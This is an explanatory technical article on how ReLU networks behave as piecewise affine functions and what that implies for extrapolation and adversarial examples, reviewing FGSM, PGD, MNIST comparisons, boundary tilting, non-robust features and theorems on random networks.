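# Linearity and extrapolation in neural networks on out-of-distribution inputs

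## What it means for a network to be linear, and for an input to be out-of-distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as labeled photographs. The network extrapolates when it predicts outputs for inputs outside the range of those examples. Many networks are close to linear around any single input, meaning that a small change in the input produces a proportional change in the output. This helps in working out how they extrapolate, because a straight line is easy to extend, but it is hard to know how far the same line applies. For the most common networks, that depends on how their layers fit together.

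### Layers, scores and confidence

Each layer of a network begins with an affine map, Wx + b, which is a linear map plus a constant. W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets. A chain of affine maps is only another affine map, so designers put a non-linear activation function between the layers. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit is one entry of a layer, computed by applying the activation function to a weighted sum of the layer's inputs.

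In a classifier the last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's confidence is the probability of its top class, which depends only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Multiplying every logit by the same large number therefore doesn't change the predicted class but pushes the confidence towards 100%, whether or not the input resembles any class.

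### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

Take one input and note which hidden units are on (positive) and which are off. While that pattern holds, every ReLU multiplies its argument by 1 or by 0, and both are linear operations. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the pattern of each layer as a diagonal matrix S of ones and zeros. A network with two hidden layers then becomes

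f(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out the brackets leaves a single affine map, Vx + a, with V = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁. The same holds for convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling, the standard parts of image models.

The inputs that share an on/off pattern of hidden units form a convex set with flat sides. Each unit's state gives one linear inequality, which defines a half-space, and the set is the intersection of these half-spaces. The network applies one affine map throughout the set. Any set of inputs on which the network applies a single affine map is called a linear region, and a network that divides its whole input space into such regions is piecewise affine. The function is continuous, so at a boundary between two regions the values match and only the slopes change.

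There are finitely many regions, because N units that are each on or off allow at most 2^N patterns. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) states this bound. Some regions must be unbounded, because a ray from the origin meets each convex region in at most one unbroken stretch, and finitely many stretches can cover an infinite ray only if one of them is infinite. Hein and colleagues prove as a lemma that each ray stays within one region past some distance. From there on, the network computes a single affine map along that ray.

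Inside a bounded area, by contrast, being piecewise affine is hardly a restriction. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network. By their bound, eleven layers are enough for an input of 784 pixels, but the bound gives little information about how wide those layers must be. With enough pieces, a ReLU network can approximate any continuous curve over a limited range, but it cannot keep curving beyond the last boundary between pieces.

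Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a region in use. Some use the on/off pattern and others use the resulting affine map, which can be the same for two patterns. Under all six, exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that in a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is (the proof excludes a negligible set of degenerate weights). In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than regions that did not.

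None of this is exact for smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU, which curve slightly everywhere. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a 2023 survey, mentions topological measures and piecewise linear approximations as substitutes for counting regions. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that results about ReLU do not carry over automatically, because a network of GELU units need not have the shape of a single unit, which rises in a straight line on one side and fades to zero on the other.

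### Local linearity and linearisation error

The gradient of a function at x, written ∇f(x), lists the slope of the output along each coordinate of the input. It gives the first-order prediction for a nearby point x + d:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

Local linearity is how well this prediction holds at nearby inputs, and the linearisation error is the difference between the predicted and actual values. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) define γ(ε, x) as the maximum absolute error over all changes to x of at most ε per coordinate. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls the linearisation error the "linearity approximation error".

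Both works measure the linearisation error on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Because softmax and the logarithm are nonlinear, a classifier whose logits are affine has no linearisation error in its logits but some in its loss. Errors measured on the logits are therefore not comparable with errors measured on the loss.

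Another definition uses the gradient. Following earlier work by Bubeck and others, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, call a network locally linear at an input if the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its size over any step much shorter than √d, where d is now the number of input coordinates. The network is exactly linear at what they call the microscopic scale, where no ReLU switches, and highly non-linear at the macroscopic scale. Between these is the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example (an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model misclassifies it). Whether the network is linear at this scale has to be measured.

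A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

| Inputs | Units that are on | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | the first | x |
| x above 1 | both | 2 − x |

Two units have four possible on/off patterns, but the second unit is never on without the first, so there are only three regions. One layer of two units can produce at most three regions on a line.

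At x = 0.5 the value is 0.5 and the slope is 1. The first-order prediction for x = 0.9 is 0.9, which is exact. For x = 2 the prediction is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, but the true value is 0. The whole error comes from the breakpoint at x = 1, where the slope drops by 2. Since x = 2 is one unit past the breakpoint, the error is 1 × 2 = 2. If the slope had changed by only 0.1, the error would have been 0.1. The error depends on how much the slope changes at each boundary between the two inputs and how far the path continues past it, so the number of boundaries is a poor guide to the error.

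Extrapolating with the gradient from x = 2, where the slope is −1, gives −98 at x = 100, which is exactly the network's output. This works over a distance of 98, even though it failed over a distance of 1.5 before, because there is no breakpoint beyond x = 1 and the slope stays at −1. But a gradient can predict a network's output perfectly at a point where the output itself is badly wrong. If the training data had covered only the range from 0 to 2 and came from a hump that stays at zero afterwards, the network would fit the hump perfectly and still give −98 at x = 100, where the correct value is 0.

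### Linear in the input, linear in the parameters

Much theoretical work on "linearised" networks, such as *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), uses a Taylor expansion in the weights around their values at the start of training, rather than the expansion in the input described above. The expansion in the weights is accurate when training hardly moves them, which can be proved in certain settings.

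Linearity in the parameters and linearity in the input are independent properties. The formula a·x² + c is linear in its parameters a and c but curved in x. The formula u·w·x, a network of two layers with one unit each and no activation function, is linear in x but not in its parameters, because u and w are multiplied together. Linearity in the input bears directly on how a fixed, trained network extrapolates. Linearity in the parameters helps explain which function training finds, and some proofs about extrapolation use it for that purpose.

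### Three ways to be out-of-distribution

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. The term covers inputs that have little else in common.

Adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacks are commonly limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, and a person still sees the same picture. Such images can still count as out-of-distribution. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described adversarial examples as points without high probability under the data distribution, and Qin and colleagues treat an attack as a cause of distribution shift. Because the change is small, the gradient at the original input is the natural tool for predicting its effect.

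Far-away inputs have a large norm, or length as vectors. The standard way to construct them is to multiply an input by ever larger numbers. The gradient at the original input may then be useless, and the affine map of the outermost region determines the output. This case is limited for images because their pixels lie between 0 and 1. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has a norm of at most 28, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem about unbounded inputs does not apply directly to images.

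Natural and synthetic shifts change an image's content but keep its pixels in their normal range. Examples are a sketch given to a network trained on photographs, and plain noise. Hein and colleagues made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. They also tested networks on images from a different dataset, such as clothing given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Such inputs differ from the training data by far more than an adversarial budget allows, but they never reach the outermost region, where the network stays on a single map. Neither the local gradient nor that outermost map is enough to predict what the network will do with them, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

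### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues makes an adversarial example in one step:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇L(x))

L is the loss for the correct label, and the gradient is with respect to the input. The formula follows from the first-order prediction that a change d raises the loss by ∇L(x)·d. If no coordinate of d may exceed ε in size, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method treats the loss as linear across the whole budget, but the step is optimal under the weaker condition that no component of the gradient changes sign within the budget. Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, meets this condition even though its loss is curved, so FGSM finds the worst possible change for it. FGSM's success on deep networks was part of the argument that near-linearity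 causes adversarial examples.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size α is usually well below ε, and Π moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the limit. PGD needs gradients that lead to higher loss from its starting point, and local maxima with similar losses, so that it matters little which one it reaches. It does not need the loss to be linear over the whole budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether the maxima have similar losses on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five examples. The attack ended at many different local maxima, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers acknowledge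 that isolated higher maxima may exist, and conjecture only that gradient-based attacks will not find them.

The two-unit network shows how FGSM and PGD differ when f itself is the loss and x can change by up to 1.5. From x = 0.5, FGSM jumps to x = 2, where f is 0, lower than at the start. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the peak at x = 1 in two steps. From x = −0.5, where the slope is zero, neither attack moves, although the peak is within the 1.5 limit. Random restarts let PGD reach the peak, because a third of the permitted starting points lie where f is rising. In a real network, this problem is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

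For this reason, a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it. Robust accuracy, which Qin and colleagues call adversarial accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. They trained a ReLU network on adversarial examples and tested it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. It classified 85.58% of unaltered images correctly, 56.32% under a weak attack and 46.89% under their strongest attack. The share of images it would classify correctly under every change within the budget is therefore at most 46.89%, and a better attack might lower that bound.

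## Handwritten digits: linear, maxout and radial basis networks compared

Szegedy and co-workers, who described adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, suspected that the networks were too non-linear, with wrong answers lying in tiny pockets scattered so finely through the input space that every image has one nearby. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when an input has many dimensions. As part of their evidence, they compared three models on the MNIST digits: a linear classifier, a maxout network, which is piecewise affine, and a radial basis network, whose units respond only near a stored point.

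### How small changes add up

Take a single linear unit with weight vector w and n inputs. Adding a perturbation η to the input x changes the unit's output from w·x to w·x + w·η. With a limit of ε per element, the largest increase comes, as in FGSM, from following the signs, η = ε·sign(w):

w·η = ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε·n·m

Here m is the average absolute weight. The limit ε applies to each input separately and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, but the sum grows with n.

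An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has an absolute value of 0.05 and ε is 0.25. The aligned perturbation changes the output by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. With random signs, the 784 contributions of ±0.0125 mostly cancel, and the typical change is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but alignment makes the effect 28 times larger. If the output is the gap between two logits, a change of 9.8 can turn 99.3% confidence in the right class into 99.3% confidence in the wrong one.

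Larger images need less change per pixel to shift the output by a given amount, provided the average weight stays the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. The smallest step that 8-bit storage can record is 1/255. With m = 0.05, changing each value by that much shifts the output by 29.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately make deep networks nearly linear, because nearly linear units are easier to train. Even networks of sigmoid units, which follow an S-shaped curve, need careful tuning to keep the units on its steep, nearly linear middle part. An attack designed for a linear model, such as FGSM, should therefore cause errors in these networks too.

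### Three classifiers, two tests

The linear classifier in the comparison has no hidden layer. It computes ten affine logits and applies softmax to them. The maxout network has hidden units that each output the largest of several affine functions, so it is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network. The radial basis function (RBF) network has no hidden layer either, and gives each digit class a probability of the form

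p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ))

where μ is a stored centre and the matrix B sets how fast the probability falls with distance from it.

The researchers attacked the networks with FGSM, using ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. For the noise test, they generated 10,000 images, drawing each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise has no correct class, so they counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 0.5.

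| Classifier | FGSM error | Average confidence when wrong | Noise error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| RBF, no hidden layer | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | no errors |

The RBF network's confidence can fall to 1.2% because its class probabilities are separate and can all be near zero at once. With softmax, the ten probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 10%. An FGSM step that changes every pixel by 0.25 moves the image a distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7, and the RBF output shrinks exponentially with squared distance from a centre. The network's average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%, and the drop to 1.2% follows mostly from the shape of the RBF function. So does the 0% error on noise, which lies far from every stored centre.

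Error did not consistently rise with linearity, since on noise the maxout network did much worse than the purely linear classifier. Some of that gap came from the final layer. Replacing softmax with ten independent sigmoid outputs reduced the maxout error from 98.35% to 68%. The 68% figure is fairer to compare with the RBF network's 0%, because independent outputs can reject every class, while softmax has to divide 100% among the digits. The noise is also an extreme input, with half its pixels negative and a norm of about 28, the maximum for a valid image of this size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on such noise without losing accuracy on digits, although adding one gradient step to the noise brought the errors back. A piecewise affine network can therefore learn to reject one kind of far-away input while remaining vulnerable to another.

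Training with random noise was also a poor defence against the aligned attack, as expected given that random noise tends to cancel in the sum. A maxout network trained on digits with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Combining models helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed against only one of its members.

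### Different models, the same wrong digit

The ensemble result is an instance of transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also causes errors in another. The models often choose the same wrong class, which is hard to explain if each model's errors lie in its own scattered regions of input space. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. That classifier learns similar weights from different parts of the data, so a perturbation aligned with those weights should push all the models towards the same wrong class.

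The test used adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network. On the examples that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. These figures depend partly on how often each classifier makes mistakes. When a classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, softmax chose the same digit as maxout 84.6% of the time and RBF 54.3%. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that softmax misclassified about 65% of the examples that the maxout network got wrong, and RBF about 29%.

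Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give a match 11% of the time. The 84.6% is good evidence that the maxout network and the linear classifier err in a common direction. The RBF network's lower figure of 54.3% fits the hypothesis, but it is still far above chance for a model that is supposed to be non-linear. The RBF network matched softmax at nearly the same rate, 53.6%, and the researchers concluded from this that its behaviour has a strong linear component. Similarity between digits could produce some of this agreement without any linearity, since a distorted 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0 by almost any measure. Comparing these results with the models' shared mistakes on ordinary digits would help separate the two explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and acknowledged that it doesn't account for all the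 shared mistakes.

Transfer also has limits that would be surprising if the models shared a single linear classifier. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a large study in which targeted examples, made to produce one chosen wrong class, did not transfer between architectures. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an example of two models trained on the same inputs that were vulnerable to different small perturbations.

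### Easy to train, easy to perturb

Because RBF units are much harder to push into confident mistakes, Goodfellow and colleagues tried building deep networks from them and from other kinds of quadratic unit. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error even on its training set. They concluded that models which are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb, and hoped that better optimisation methods would remove this trade-off.

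RBF units are hard to train in deep networks because their output is nearly flat far from the centre. Gradient descent needs the loss to respond when a weight changes, and in a deep network that response has to pass through every unit on the way to the output. A linear unit passes it on at full strength. For an RBF unit of the form exp(−r²), where r is the distance from the centre, the slope at r = 3 is about −0.0007, so almost nothing gets through. This flatness blocks an attacker's gradient with respect to the input, but it also blocks the training signal. RBF units also generalise poorly, because a digit that has moved a few pixels may be far from the stored centre. A linear unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary, so it easily covers new examples of a class, but it also responds to many meaningless inputs.

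The trade-off had exceptions. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports good accuracy on MNIST from an RBF layer on top of a small convolutional network, with a different cost function and an option to reject an input. Adjusting the threshold to reject more inputs made the network more robust but also raised its error rate on ordinary digits. Other strongly non-linear units followed.

In the 2014 result, the RBF network still chose the wrong digit for 55.4% of the attacked images, though with only 1.2% confidence. That low confidence is useful only if a later step discards uncertain inputs, and even then an attacker can make the system reject a legible digit. Goodfellow and colleagues do not report the RBF network's error rate on clean digits, so it is unclear how many of those mistakes the attack caused.

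The choice of attack also favors the RBF network. FGSM is already the strongest possible attack on logistic regression, and it raised that model's error at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For an RBF network, the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the output a distance of 7 away, so a stronger attack might find many more errors. The network's 55.4% error is therefore a lower bound on its worst-case error, while a stronger attack could barely raise the linear classifier's 99.9%. The noise test avoids this problem because it uses no gradient, but it measures whether a model rejects nonsense, not whether it recognizes altered digits.

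### Measuring the path of the attack

FGSM often reaches a misclassified image in one gradient step, but this does not show that the network is linear along the way. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested for linearity with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses into another linear region. Lines from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions. In normally trained networks, the median line had 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The gradients further along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

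The number of regions is a poor guide to the linearisation error, but the 250% difference in the gradient is harder to dismiss. With a difference that large, the first gradient can't be used to predict how much the output will change. But FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient to stay the same, and a gradient that grew to 3.5 times its original size without changing direction would also differ by 250%. Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear explanation by plotting the ten logits for one digit as ε varied. They found long, nearly straight stretches on which the wrong class stayed the same.

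Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance, so the more robust networks were also the more linear ones. This is harder to reconcile than their first finding with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Defenders of the claim can answer that the vulnerability comes from steepness, since under the formula ε·n·m a linear unit with small weights is safe. But then "too linear" is the wrong description of the fault, and they have to explain why training produces weights that are large in the wrong directions.

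### Whether more pixels make attacks easier

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the derivation itself. The change w·η grows with n, but so does the original output w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. What matters is the ratio between them, and that stays constant. For a linear classifier with offset b, an attack with budget ε can change the decision only if

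ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ| > |w·x + b|

and both sides may grow together.

To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for a wide margin between two classes, on each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the decision for 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier more vulnerable.

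They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The SVM learned weights near zero on the left and near one on the right, so its score is roughly the sum of the 5,000 pixels on the right. The score is about 0 for the black class and 5,000 for the white class, and the boundary is at 2,500. Adding 0.25 to each pixel of a black half raises the score by 1,250, which is not enough to reach the boundary. Reaching it takes 0.5 per pixel, which turns the black half grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

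The example refutes the literal claim that linearity plus many dimensions is enough. Whether dimension matters in practice depends on how the original score, w·x, grows with n. Interpolated pixels repeat existing information, so their contributions to w·x share a sign and add up in proportion to n, just as the perturbation's do. If the contributions have mixed signs, w·x grows only as √n, and the perturbation's effect becomes larger relative to it. Standard weight initialization produces this second case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the sum of the absolute gradient components grows as √n for many common architectures. Going from an MNIST digit to the 224-by-224 colour photograph would then multiply the effect of a fixed ε by about 14, compared with 192 under the formula with a constant average weight.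 The proof covers untrained networks, but the paper also reports experiments in which average gradient size and vulnerability were closely related.

### Boundary tilting

The perturbation that makes a linear classifier on MNIST label a 3 as a 7 is plainly visible, whereas those that mislead deep networks on photographs are faint and look like random noise. Tanay and Griffin showed that the MNIST perturbation resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. They traced the difference between the two kinds of perturbation to the direction of the weight vector.

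Suppose that one class lies at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, while a second coordinate, x₂, is almost exactly zero for all the data. A classifier with the score x₁ separates the classes, and each point is a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ classifies the data identically, because x₂ contributes almost nothing, but its tilted boundary lies about 0.1 from each point. An attacker who can change x₂ can easily move a point across this boundary, and testing on ordinary images would not reveal the problem. In general, tilting a boundary along a direction in which the data barely varies leaves accuracy almost unchanged and can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data.

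Tanay and Griffin measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. For an SVM trained on 3s and 7s, the tilt was 4° with strong regularisation, which discourages the SVM from fitting its training images too closely, and 83° with weak regularisation. At weak settings, the error on training images fell towards zero while the error on new images rose, and the adversarial perturbations became faint and noise-like. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a non-linear form of the same overfitting.

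Their own results show that overfitting is an incomplete explanation. When they rescaled the pixels to equalise their variation before training, the tilt rose to about 86° even with the regularisation chosen for the best performance, yet accuracy improved, with a test error of only 1.2%. The account also places adversarial examples off the surface on which the data lies. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work that found them on that surface as well, and states that there is still no consensus on their cause.

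Boundary tilting is compatible with much of the linear explanation. The tilted classifiers are exactly linear, and the attack on them works through the sum w·η. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) also supports using linear classifiers as a guide, because its main predictions about how error under attack changes with overparameterisation held in a two-layer ReLU network. But a linear classifier can be safe or fragile depending on where its weights point, so linearity cannot distinguish safe classifiers from fragile ones.

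### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a different reason for the direction of the weights. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training does not discourage the use of such features because it rewards only accuracy.

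Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose another class at random, altered the image slightly so that a normally trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures simply look mislabelled, such as a dog with the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently misclassify unaltered images. Accuracy on those images was still 43.7%.

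A second network learned about real images from the perturbations, which would be impossible if they exploited only accidents of the first network's fit. This is strong evidence against overfitting as the whole cause. It also gives another explanation of transfer, which is that different models learn the same fragile features because those features are in the data. In a test with five architectures, adversarial examples transferred more often to the ones that learned more from the relabelled images. Shared features could therefore explain why softmax and maxout agree on MNIST, even if deep networks do not generally resemble linear ones.

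In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features used by an attack-resistant network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network classified 48.2% of test images correctly under attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images and attacked in the same way. Evidently, the robustness of piecewise affine networks can vary greatly with the training data, so the non-linearity of their units isn't the only thing that determines it.

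This account does not explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues mention perturbations that another researcher constructed to mislead a network without carrying any learnable information about the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category. Researchers also disagree about how real the fragile features are. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), features taken from networks trained on labelled images are much less useful under other methods of training.

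A defender of the linear view can accept most of this, since Ilyas and colleagues illustrate fragile features with a theoretical model that is linear. In their model, two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the most accurate classifier has the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

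Suppose that one feature averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Alone, the first gives 84% accuracy and the second 98%. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class then scores 1 + 4 = 5, but lowering each feature by 0.2 reduces the score by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2, as given by ε·n·m, which changes the decision. The weight vector is tilted 83° from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, as boundary tilting describes. But this tilt raises accuracy from 84% to 99%, so collecting more data would not remove it.

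## How far from an input its gradient still predicts the output

The linear explanation of adversarial examples assumes that the gradient at an image still roughly predicts the network's output at the misclassified image an attack produces. How plausible this is depends on the distance between the two images. For a linear function with random weights, that distance is short and easy to derive.

### Why a random linear function changes sign nearby

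Let f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction in d dimensions, and let the sign of f be the predicted class. The shortest path from x to the boundary f = 0 runs parallel to w and has length

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖·|cos θ|

where θ is the angle between w and x. Here cos θ is one component of a random unit vector. The squares of all d components add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and the boundary typically lies at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d.

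A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the boundary is at a distance of about 1.8% of ‖x‖. For an MNIST digit the distance is 3.6%, and for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph it is 0.26%. The usual attack limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value, lets an attack change a uniformly mid-grey image by about 6% of its norm, which is more than enough to reach the boundary of a typical random linear function.

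The argument extends to curved functions whose gradient barely changes on the way to the boundary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use this bound on the linearisation error of a step u:

|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u| ≤ ‖u‖ × (largest ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ over all ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖)

Suppose f(x) = 1 and the gradient at x has length 1. If f were exactly linear, a step of length 1 against the gradient would reach the boundary. If instead the gradient can change by up to 0.25 within a distance of 2, a step of length 2 still lowers f by at least 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, to −0.5 or below. So f can change sign within a few multiples of ‖x‖/√d of x even if it is only roughly linear, and only over that distance.

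### Three distance scales

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) defines three scales by the length of a step from an input. The input has d coordinates and length √d, so each coordinate is about 1 in size. Microscopic steps are much shorter than 1, mesoscopic steps are much shorter than √d, and macroscopic steps are comparable to √d.

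A network with 3,072 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units, with random weights and no offsets, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Each unit switches at a flat boundary through the origin. A random boundary of this kind separates two points with probability φ/π, where φ is the angle between them as seen from the origin. The gradient is a sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, with random signs, and its change relative to its original length comes to about √(2φ/π). For steps at right angles to x, in a direction chosen without regard to the weights, the averages are:

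| Step as a share of ‖x‖ | Units that switch, out of 10,000 | Change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1 | 1.4% |
| 1.8% | 57 | 11% |
| 10% | 317 | 25% |
| 100% | 2,500 | 71% |

The exactly affine region around x typically ends at a distance of 0.03% of ‖x‖. A random linear function changes sign at about 1.8%, sixty times as far. By that distance, the path has crossed about 57 region boundaries, but the gradient has changed by only 11%. Doubling the number of hidden units would double the number of boundaries but leave the last column unchanged, because each unit would contribute less. At a distance of ‖x‖, which is roughly the distance to an unrelated input, the original gradient predicts the output poorly.

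### What the theorems about random networks require

The table describes a random direction, but an attack follows the gradient, which depends on the same weights as the function. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bounded the change in the gradient for every direction. For smooth activation functions, they showed that the output at x is at most a constant, the size of the gradient is at least a constant, and the curvature is roughly 1/√d. A step of length R then changes the gradient by about R/√d, which is negligible when R is much smaller than √d. One gradient step of constant length therefore changes the sign of the output with high probability. The length of that step relative to ‖x‖ is of order 1/√d, as in the linear case.

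In experiments on random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single gradient step changed the sign of the output for every sampled input once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50. The step length needed to do this stayed about the same as both grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, although the deeper ones needed larger dimensions and widths before the sign changed for every input.

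Bartlett and colleagues proved the result for deeper ReLU networks by splitting the change in the gradient into one term per layer. The narrowest layer before a given point in the network matters most in their proof, because it limits how many dimensions the image of a small ball around x can occupy. They also showed that depth needs a limit, because random networks whose depth grows as a power of d can compute a nearly constant function, which leaves no sign change to find.

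Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the upper limit on width in earlier proofs and showed that exponentially wide networks are no safer. But they proved less about linearity. Their proof shows that the network is approximately linear along the line of the gradient step, and it does not cover the rest of the neighbourhood. A hidden layer with weight matrix W responds to x only through Wx, so the part of W that acts at right angles to x remains random even after one knows the layer's output. They used this to work out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the gradient step.

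| Result | Hidden layers | Width | Activation function | Near-linearity proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | One | Less than exponential in d | Non-constant, with bounded slope and curvature | In a ball around x |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | One | At least of order log⁶ d, and well below exp(d^0.24) | ReLU | In a ball around x |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Smallest layer or input dimension at least a fixed power of the logarithm of the largest | ReLU | In a ball around x |
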